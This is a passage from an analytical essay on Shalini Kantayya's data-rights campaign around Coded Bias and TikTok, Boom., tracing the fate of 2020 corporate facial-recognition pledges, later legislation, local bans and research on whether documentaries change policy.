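In *Beyond Resilience*, a 2021 essay for the documentary organization Firelight Media, Kantayya traces her view that data rights are civil rights to a screening of *Coded Bias* at the Human Rights Watch Film Festival in New York. She asked British data rights lawyers, whom she does not name, to help her draft a declaration that would be "part poetry" and part policy framework. The EU listed data protection as a fundamental right in its charter of 2000, though she credits the later GDPR with being the first law in the world to treat data rights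 as human rights. Her declaration followed the 2018 Toronto Declaration, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, which applied human rights law to AI.

The result was Coded Bias' *Universal Declaration of Data Rights as Human Rights*, a one-page petition. Kantayya counts nine statements in it, but the published text is unnumbered, and its specific demands divide more naturally into ten. Many of these demands closely follow the GDPR.

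| Demand in the declaration | Nearest rule in the GDPR |
|---|---|
| No invasive surveillance; lawful, fair and transparent use of data | The same three standards for data use |
| No profit from data without "willful consent" | Consent, but also five other legal grounds |
| Limits on use and sale; notice of who holds data, why and for how long | Purpose limits and notice |
| Access, correction and erasure | All three, with exceptions |
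| A right to object without losing basic services | A right to object in some cases |
| No biometric or other sensitive data without consent | Explicit consent or another listed exception |
| A pause on police use of facial recognition | None |
| Continuing checks of algorithms for accuracy, bias and harm | Risk assessments, mostly by the company itself |
| No discrimination based on other people's data | No direct equivalent |
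| A right to sue, with elected leaders in charge | A right to sue, but independent regulators in charge |

Two of these demands, consent for holding personal data and testing algorithms for bias, can conflict. Checking an algorithm for racial bias usually requires knowing the race of the people it scored. If companies may hold that information only with consent, and the people who consent differ from those who refuse, the test can miss the bias. European lawmakers faced this problem and wrote a limited exception for bias testing into the AI Act.

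Kantayya says the groups she approached as partners included Amnesty International, Color of Change, Fight for the Future, the ACLU of Massachusetts, Big Brother Watch, the Algorithmic Justice League, Media Justice and Mijente. A social media campaign began on May 17, 2021. She reported more than 800 signatures on the declaration, a modest number for a film on Netflix. She planned to take it to Capitol Hill and was working with Color of Change on a screening for the Congressional Black Caucus, but she did not mention delivering the declaration in any of five 2022 interviews about her next film. The approach still has support from Demos, whose *A declaration on digital rights* (2026) urges the British government to adopt its own declaration.

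### From faces to feeds

In *TikTok, Boom.*, Kantayya turned from software that identifies people to software that predicts what they will watch, which doesn't require their names. In *‘TikTok, Boom.’ director*, Chiriguayo reports her explanation that the app records how many seconds a person spends on each video, then sorts both videos and audiences into groups. She told WNYC Studios that it also uses a person's IP address and inferred gender. In Science & Film's *The Dystopian and Utopian of TikTok in TikTok, Boom*, she described it as an algorithm "you're not giving inputs to". Viewing time is technically an input, but users supply it without deciding to, so it is hard to say what they have consented to.

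The Wall Street Journal tested this in 2021 with more than 100 automated accounts. One lingered on sad videos, and after about 36 minutes of viewing, 93 percent of what TikTok showed it was about sadness or depression. This shows how fast TikTok can narrow a feed, but real teenagers have more varied interests than a program built to linger on one subject, so the test doesn't measure how often this happens to them.

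Kantayya also warns that the algorithm can know a child "better than a parent" by the age of 18, a point she credits to Scott Drury, who appears in the film. A 2015 study by Wu Youyou and colleagues lends this some support. Using about 150 of an adult's Facebook likes, a model predicted that person's answers to a personality questionnaire better than a family member could. Those answers may be enough to sell advertising, but they cover only a small part of what a parent knows.

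The film's other subject is moderation that users can't see. In Digital Trends' *TikTok, Boom director on showcasing the pleasures and pitfalls of TikTok* (2022), she said leaked rules required moderators in Germany to limit the reach of LGBTQ and disabled users, supposedly to protect them from bullying, and moderators in Brazil to "ban" ugly or poor people. News reports from 2019 and 2020 support most of this, although the published Brazilian rules mainly kept such videos out of the recommended feed. TikTok said it had dropped the policies.

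Her argument is weaker in the case of Feroza Aziz, a teenager who hid a message about China's imprisonment of Uyghurs inside a makeup tutorial. TikTok removed the video and blamed a moderation error. Barrett reports that ByteDance did suppress material about the Uyghurs and Tiananmen Square, so suspicion is reasonable, but that doesn't establish why TikTok removed Aziz's video. The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires platforms to give users reasons when they remove or demote a post, which addresses Kantayya's complaint about hidden ranking more directly than the GDPR does.

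### Were children's laws really that old?

Kantayya told Digital Trends that American child protection laws "haven't been updated since the advent of the Internet", which is wrong as stated. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in 1998 because of the internet, and the FTC expanded its rules in 2013 to cover photos, location and tracking identifiers. But the statute protects only children under 13 and mostly requires a parent's consent before a site collects their data. It doesn't regulate what an algorithm recommends to them, which was her main concern.

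The FTC has since tightened its rules again. Clym's *Children's online privacy looks different this school year, even without COPPA 2.0* (2026) describes the changes, which come as Congress debates extending protection to teenagers. The House passed a children's online safety package in June 2026 by 267 to 117. The package omitted a legal duty for platforms to guard against harm (a "duty of care"), which senators consider essential, according to Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026). In August, a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own, which cover addictive design (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

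In August 2026, TikTok agreed to pay $400 million to settle a lawsuit that accused it of breaking the old law by knowingly letting children under 13 open accounts without their parents' consent. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that TikTok admitted no wrongdoing. The last $100 million is due only when a court lifts a 2019 order against TikTok's predecessor, according to JURIST's *TikTok reaches $400 million settlement with US Justice Department over children’s privacy* (2026).

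European regulators have challenged app design itself. In February 2026 the European Commission, also relying on the Digital Services Act, reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendation system were illegally addictive, which TikTok denies. Features like these can leave a child unable to put the phone down even if she has agreed to every use of her data.

### Does it matter who owns TikTok?

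Kantayya told Monsters & Critics that it was bizarre for President Trump to go after a company "just because it had Chinese origins", and that governance should apply "regardless of the nationality of tech companies". She told Chiriguayo that anti-Chinese xenophobia during the pandemic had made the dispute worse. She also took the security problem seriously, since Chinese companies must hand over data when their government asks. The tracking of Baker-White shows that the security fears weren't based only on prejudice.

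Congress ordered ByteDance in 2024 to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. In January 2026 a joint venture took over the business. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati firm MGX each own 15 percent of the venture, and ByteDance owns 19.9 percent. The Justice Department's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concluded that federal employees may use the app again, because ByteDance no longer controls it and the venture is retraining the algorithm on American data. The opinion relies heavily on a letter from the venture's general counsel.

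Markey (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to the venture to object that ByteDance still licenses the algorithm to it and that the venture had not explained what retraining involves. He cited an estimate that TikTok's algorithms contain two billion lines of code, which would take three years to review.

In February, Barrett wrote of evidence that TikTok, under its new owners, was blocking posts critical of Trump's immigration policy. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, one of the groups Kantayya had approached about her declaration, said that one set of worries about propaganda and privacy had replaced another. That is a good argument for Kantayya's view that the same rules should apply to every owner. American users still can't check what the algorithm promotes or suppresses.

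### Other people's data

The main objection to data rights of this kind is that one person's consent can't control what a company learns from everyone else. Suppose 50,000 people agree to share their medical records and viewing histories, and a company finds that those who linger on certain late-night videos often have depression. A woman who has never shared a medical record lingers on the same videos, and the company starts treating her as depressed. Withholding her records doesn't prevent this, because the company learned the pattern from other people's records.

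Something similar has already happened with DNA. In 2018, California police identified Joseph DeAngelo, the Golden State Killer, through distant relatives who had put their genetic data on a genealogy site. Few people regret that arrest, but the same method could identify a protester from DNA left on a discarded coffee cup.

Salomé Viljoen developed the objection in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). She argued that individual control isn't enough because data about one person affects how companies treat others, so people need to govern it collectively and democratically.

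The Coded Bias declaration partly meets this. Its signers refuse to let others' data "discriminate against us by association", and they want the public to decide democratically how police use facial recognition. Neither demand depends on individual consent. But in the clause on other people's data, the signers also object to "assumptions about who we are". Read literally, that would stop a doctor from estimating a patient's risk of heart disease from earlier patients. A workable law would have to list the inferences that employers, insurers, platforms and police may not act on, which the declaration doesn't do. Its right of erasure wouldn't solve this, because the woman in the example could delete her whole account and the company would still have the pattern it learned from the other 50,000.

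## How does she think film and public pressure change technology policy?

Kantayya's declaration has no force unless lawmakers or companies act on it, and she thinks getting them to act starts with emotion. On Pondering AI she called films "the sharpest tool that I have to make social change" and borrowed the critic Roger Ebert's idea that a film is an empathy machine. She said she starts a film with a person on a journey, never with politics. That way, a viewer with no interest in biased software comes to care about Joy Buolamwini and, through her, about the software.

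She also cited the playwright Bertolt Brecht for the idea that people fail to act from a lack of feeling rather than a lack of knowledge. Brecht is a surprising source for this, since he wanted audiences to keep enough distance from his characters to judge them. Kantayya also stresses knowledge herself. At a Worcester Polytechnic Institute event in April 2021, she said that "literacy is the spark that is going to make change", according to WPI's *Spring Science Week Featured Discussion on Documentary, 'Coded Bias'* (2021). She would start teaching it at about age ten, when many children get a smartphone, by explaining data collection and why two people see different ads.

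In September 2020 Kantayya told Stanford HAI that research by Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and Deborah Raji and the people protesting in the streets had changed company policy on facial recognition. By spring 2021 she had a "recipe" that also included a more diverse industry and mass education about AI.

### Literacy, independence and inclusion

The film's best example of people using literacy is the Brooklyn tenants who fought facial recognition at the entrance to their building. In *Connecting global conversations on ethical AI*, an Accelerating AI Ethics podcast episode, Buolamwini recalls that they used her website to show older neighbors what the fight was about. The landlord dropped the plan in November 2019. But the tenants were already organizing when she met them, and they had heard about the plan early because their building was rent-regulated and the landlord needed the state's permission.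 Job applicants usually get no such notice when a program rejects their résumés, however much they know about algorithms.

Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found in 2025 that people who knew less about AI were more open to using it, partly because AI seemed magical to them. This finding fits Kantayya's complaint that people trust these systems to do "big magic", but it doesn't show that lessons at age ten would lead anyone to challenge an employer.

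Kantayya calls for scientists "unencumbered by corporate interest," but her favorite study, *Gender Shades*, is a weaker example than she suggests. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when she and Buolamwini published it, and it tested a Microsoft product. (Kantayya said all three researchers were graduate students at the time, but Gebru had finished her doctorate and Raji was an undergraduate.) Gebru's later departure from Google better supports Kantayya's concern about corporate influence. She left in December 2020 during a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.

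On inclusion, Kantayya said that women make up less than 14 percent of the industry. She told Shah that the figure was for AI researchers, which is closer to a 2019 estimate by the British foundation Nesta that about 14 percent of AI paper authors were women. She argues that diverse teams notice what others miss. In a 2020 experiment, Bo Cowgill and colleagues had about 400 engineers write programs to predict people's math performance. Programs by women and minority engineers were no less biased than the rest. However, engineers from the same group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups made them more accurate. This gives some support for mixed teams, but it doesn't suggest that one woman on a team would catch the bias.

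### What did the companies promise in June 2020?

Kantayya's main evidence that the recipe works comes from four days in June 2020. On June 8, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress in a letter that IBM no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software. The blog commentary *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* reprints the letter. On Pondering AI, Kantayya said IBM had "disrupted their entire business model" and would not research or deploy the technology at all. The second claim has some support in a news report, reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that IBM would stop research and development. But the letter was narrower, and ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* cites an Axios report that IBM would keep supporting existing customers. Facial recognition was also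 a very small part of IBM's business.

Two days later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition product. The company exempted groups that search for trafficking victims and missing children, and said it hoped Congress would use the year to write rules. Kantayya describes this moratorium accurately.

Kantayya is wrong to say that Microsoft "stopped selling facial recognition to law enforcement", because the company had promised not to start. Buolamwini made a similar claim about all three companies in TIME's *Joy Buolamwini*. On June 11, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that it had no US police departments as customers for the technology and would not sell to them until the country had a law "grounded in human rights", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). His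 promise didn't mention federal agencies, and emails obtained by the ACLU showed that Microsoft had pitched the technology to the Drug Enforcement Administration in 2017 and 2018.

Kantayya was more careful with Shah in 2020. She called the announcements a sea change but added, "Perhaps it's only a gesture."

### Why did they do it?

Research had already led Microsoft and IBM to improve their software. When Raji and Buolamwini retested the *Gender Shades* products in August 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percent for Microsoft and from 34.7 to 17 percent for IBM. Amazon's product, which they tested for the first time, had an error rate of 31 percent, and Amazon disputed the findings. Amazon also disputed a 2018 ACLU test in which Rekognition matched 28 members of Congress to mug shots (Fortune, 2020). It kept selling to police for almost two more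 years, until the moratorium began.

The protests explain the timing much better. A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on May 25, 2020, and all three announcements came within 17 days. Krishna named Floyd in his letter. Amazon later told shareholders that in early 2020, before the moratorium, it had been consulting police customers and civil society groups about stricter legal terms, which suggests it had expected to keep serving police.

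But the protests don't explain why the companies gave up facial recognition in particular. Research helps explain that, as does the organized campaigning that Kantayya mostly leaves out. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, an analyst at Access Now, a digital rights group, credited years of pressure from advocates and investors. Amazon's shareholders had voted on proposals about Rekognition two weeks before the halt.

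Facial recognition was also cheap to give up. CNBC reported that it brought IBM little revenue, and Microsoft had no police customers to lose. The blog commentary on Krishna's letter suggests that the letter may also have reduced IBM's exposure to lawsuits and boycotts. Thorbecke (2020) reports in *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition* that critics called Amazon's pause a "public relations stunt". Amazon and Microsoft both wanted a federal law, and a law that set conditions would have let them sell the technology with less risk to their reputations.

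The film probably had little to do with it. Kantayya said on Pondering AI that the film had been out for six months by then, but it had premiered at Sundance just over four months earlier and did not reach theaters until November. She mentioned the film as part of the timing and did not list it as a cause. Her original two-part explanation holds up fairly well with the campaigners and the low cost added.

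### What became of the promises?

Amazon extended its moratorium "until further notice" in May 2021, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). Common Dreams (2021) noted that Amazon gave no reason. As of May 2026, the service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, still bar police departments from using Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations, except to find missing people. But the same terms set conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must make any decision that affects someone's liberties, and the agency must disclose to the public that it uses the technology. Amazon defines these agencies broadly enough to include federal investigators, so the terms seem to allow this use by agencies that are not police departments.

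In January 2024, FedScoop reported that the Justice Department had listed an FBI project using Rekognition. Amazon denied that it had relaxed its moratorium and pointed out that Rekognition does many things besides comparing faces.

IBM's promise was even looser. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about $70 million for a British government biometrics platform, which would let police and immigration officers match faces. IBM said the work was consistent with Krishna's 2020 letter because the platform was not for mass surveillance. That is a defensible reading of the letter, but it doesn't fit Kantayya's account of what he had promised.

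Microsoft has kept its promise and added other restrictions. In 2022 it withdrew tools that guessed people's gender, age and emotions, and in 2024 it barred US police departments from using its OpenAI service for facial recognition. Congress has not passed the national law that Smith was waiting for.

### The bill that keeps coming back

Democrats introduced a bill against federal use of facial recognition in June 2020 (Vanian, 2020, *New bill would bar federal agencies from using facial-recognition technology*). Kantayya told Shah it was the first of its kind, but two Democratic senators had proposed a moratorium on federal use that February. The June bill did not pass. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2021 (Biometric Update, *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium*) and again in March 2023. *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use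 of Facial* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2023) cited reports that hundreds of agencies had used the technology.

Lawmakers reintroduced the Facial Recognition Moratorium Act in September 2026. The bill would require Congress to explicitly authorize federal biometric systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*), which is almost exactly the approval by elected officials that Kantayya says is missing. It would also make some federal grants to states conditional on the states passing matching bans (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). Congress has not passed the bill.

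Federal immigration officers have meanwhile begun using facial recognition on the street to identify people and check their citizenship, the privacy group EPIC (2026) wrote in February. People can't opt out, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) keeps the data for 15 years. *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, describes a narrower bill that would ban the technology at ICE and the border agency and make them delete the data they have collected.

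### Local bans and growing police use

Cities and states acted faster than Congress, but some later relaxed their restrictions. San Francisco passed the first city ban on facial recognition in 2019. Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020 and appear to have kept theirs. New Orleans banned police use in December 2020 but allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022.

From July 2021, Virginia required local police to get the legislature's approval before using facial recognition. A year later, it replaced that rule with one allowing products that score at least 98 percent accuracy in NIST's tests. The second law is awkward for Kantayya because it answers two of her complaints, since it requires independent testing and elected officials voted for it, yet it let police use the technology again.

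Police also sometimes get around bans. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked other agencies to run at least five face searches for them since the city's ban, and that Austin police had received results from at least 13. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private camera network for two years, outside the city's rules. The police chief paused the alerts shortly before the story came out.

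Other companies were ready to supply police. Smith had warned in 2020 that responsible companies might leave the market to less responsible ones. Clearview AI's chief executive said US police had run nearly a million searches on its system by March 2023 and two million by mid-2024. These are the company's own figures, but even half that growth would be large. Police also still arrest the wrong people. Mills reports that the ACLU filed two wrongful-arrest suits over incorrect matches in 2026, one in Maryland and one in Florida.

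Britain has gone further with live scanning, in which cameras check passing faces against a watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials between 2016 and 2019, the period Kantayya filmed. The 2020 court ruling against South Wales Police led to tighter policies, and the scanning resumed. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police used live scanning 203 times, checking more than three million faces and making 962 arrests. It counted ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. That is a very low rate, and ten cases are too few to measure bias precisely, but the imbalance is the kind Kantayya warned about. In January 2026 the government said it would increase the number of scanning vans from 10 to 50.

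Laws can be weakened or ignored, as promises can, but the public has more say over laws. A city council has to vote to loosen a ban, and residents can sue a police force that breaks the rules. Amazon could end its moratorium without anyone else's approval, and Microsoft's pledge never applied to Clearview. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested Robert Williams because of a false facial recognition match. He sued, and in 2024 the city agreed to a binding rule against arresting anyone on the basis of a facial recognition result alone. A federal court can enforce that agreement for four years.

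The EU's AI Act restricts live facial recognition in public places, but Buolamwini told Accelerating AI Ethics that just before laws pass, lobbyists propose exceptions that sound reasonable, such as finding suspects or missing children. An exception for suspects requires someone to decide who counts as one.

The newest American bans target businesses. In May 2026 Erie County, New York, which includes Buffalo, barred companies from using facial recognition after a disclosure by the supermarket chain Wegmans (Maung, 2026, *Erie County, New York, bans businesses from using facial recognition*). The anti-surveillance group S.T.O.P. has applauded Mayor Zohran Mamdani's endorsement of a New York City bill covering places open to the public, such as stores. The group's Ban the Scan coalition shares a name with the Amnesty International campaign that Kantayya promoted in 2021, which was mainly about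 the police.

### The campaign around the film

In her 2021 Firelight Media essay, Kantayya explains how her team tried to turn viewers into activists. They held a screening and panel for more than a hundred grassroots groups, then emailed each one to ask whether it would host a screening and whether it had a campaign the film could promote. The team put the answers into an activist toolkit, which also defines basic terms and was produced with help from the PBS series Independent Lens. People from the film joined panels timed to its theatrical, television and Netflix releases. Kantayya also did a live Instagram broadcast for Amnesty's campaign.

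She describes this as a trade. The groups told their members about the film, and the film's website gave viewers something to do. She says everyone asks "What can I do?" at the end of the film.

Besides the Black Caucus screening, she was working on one for all the Democrats in Congress. That seems a strange audience for a bill whose lead sponsors were already Democrats. It would have been more useful to invite Jim Jordan, a conservative Republican who, she had told Shah, looked as alarmed as the Democrats when Buolamwini testified in 2019.

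### Can a documentary change policy?

No known study measures how *Coded Bias* affected opinion or policy. The hundred groups, the 800 signatures on the declaration and the four years on Netflix show that people could see the film and that some liked it enough to sign, but not that it changed anyone's mind.

Research on Kantayya's method of following one person is mixed. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people gave an average of $2.38 to a charity after reading about one hungry girl, and $1.14 after reading statistics about hunger. But when Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 with about 1,000 people and hypothetical donations, they found no such difference.

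A full-length film may do more than a paragraph. In 2024 Marianne Reddan and colleagues reported an experiment with about 750 people, some of whom watched *Just Mercy*, a drama about a lawyer defending a man on death row. Those viewers got better at judging the emotions of formerly incarcerated men, and were about 8 percent more likely than people who saw a different film to sign a petition on voting rights for people with criminal records. This is close to the effect Kantayya hopes for, although signing a petition takes little effort.

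Shah noted that *Coded Bias* had drawn comparisons with *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's climate documentary. In 2011, Grant Jacobsen studied that film's effect by comparing areas near theaters that showed it with areas farther away. In the two months after its release, purchases of voluntary carbon offsets rose 50 percent in the nearby areas. He found little evidence that the new buyers bought offsets again a year later.

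The most encouraging study for Kantayya is about *Gasland*, a 2010 documentary on fracking for natural gas. Ion Bogdan Vasi and colleagues followed communities in the states above the Marcellus Shale, a large gas field, from 2010 to 2013. Places with local screenings saw more protest, and protest made local fracking bans more likely. Towns where people already worried about fracking were probably more likely to hold screenings, so the film's own effect is hard to isolate. Still, any influence it had on policy came through local organizers and local laws, which suggests that the screening for a hundred groups was more likely to change policy than the Netflix release, even though Netflix reached far more people.

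### Asking questions or giving answers?

Kantayya said on Pondering AI that a filmmaker's job "is really just to ask the questions". But in her Firelight essay she called the film "a tool for community organizing", and she had a petition to go with it.

Kantayya defends her approach by saying that she presents evidence but tries to ask more questions than she answers. She says *Coded Bias* is "not a gotcha film" and that many well-meaning people work at technology companies. She kept the young Chinese woman who likes social credit scoring in the film because many young Americans Kantayya had met thought the same way. She wants viewers to decide for themselves and doesn't want to lose touch with people who disagree with her.

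That is a reasonable defense of the film, but it doesn't cover the campaign, because a demand to pause police use of facial recognition is an answer. She isn't being dishonest, since she makes the film and runs the campaign openly. The difference matters more in a classroom, where a teacher who shows the film and then hands out the activist toolkit is giving students one side's materials and should probably find them something from the other side too.

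### The film after Netflix

*Coded Bias* left Netflix in April 2025. Buolamwini told Accelerating AI Ethics that this was one reason for the anniversary world tour, which keeps the conversation going without relying on any one distributor. Audiences watch the film, then discuss it with local experts. The tour visited Oxford, England, that July and later Nairobi.

Kantayya was due to appear at a screening at Washington University in St. Louis on October 27, 2025. WashU Law's *Coded Bias Screening and Q&A with Filmmaker Shalini Kantayya* announced a discussion moderated by Professor Kimberly Norwood. The topics were to include how narrative shapes law and activism, and what trade-offs Kantayya had faced in telling the story. No account of her answers has been found.
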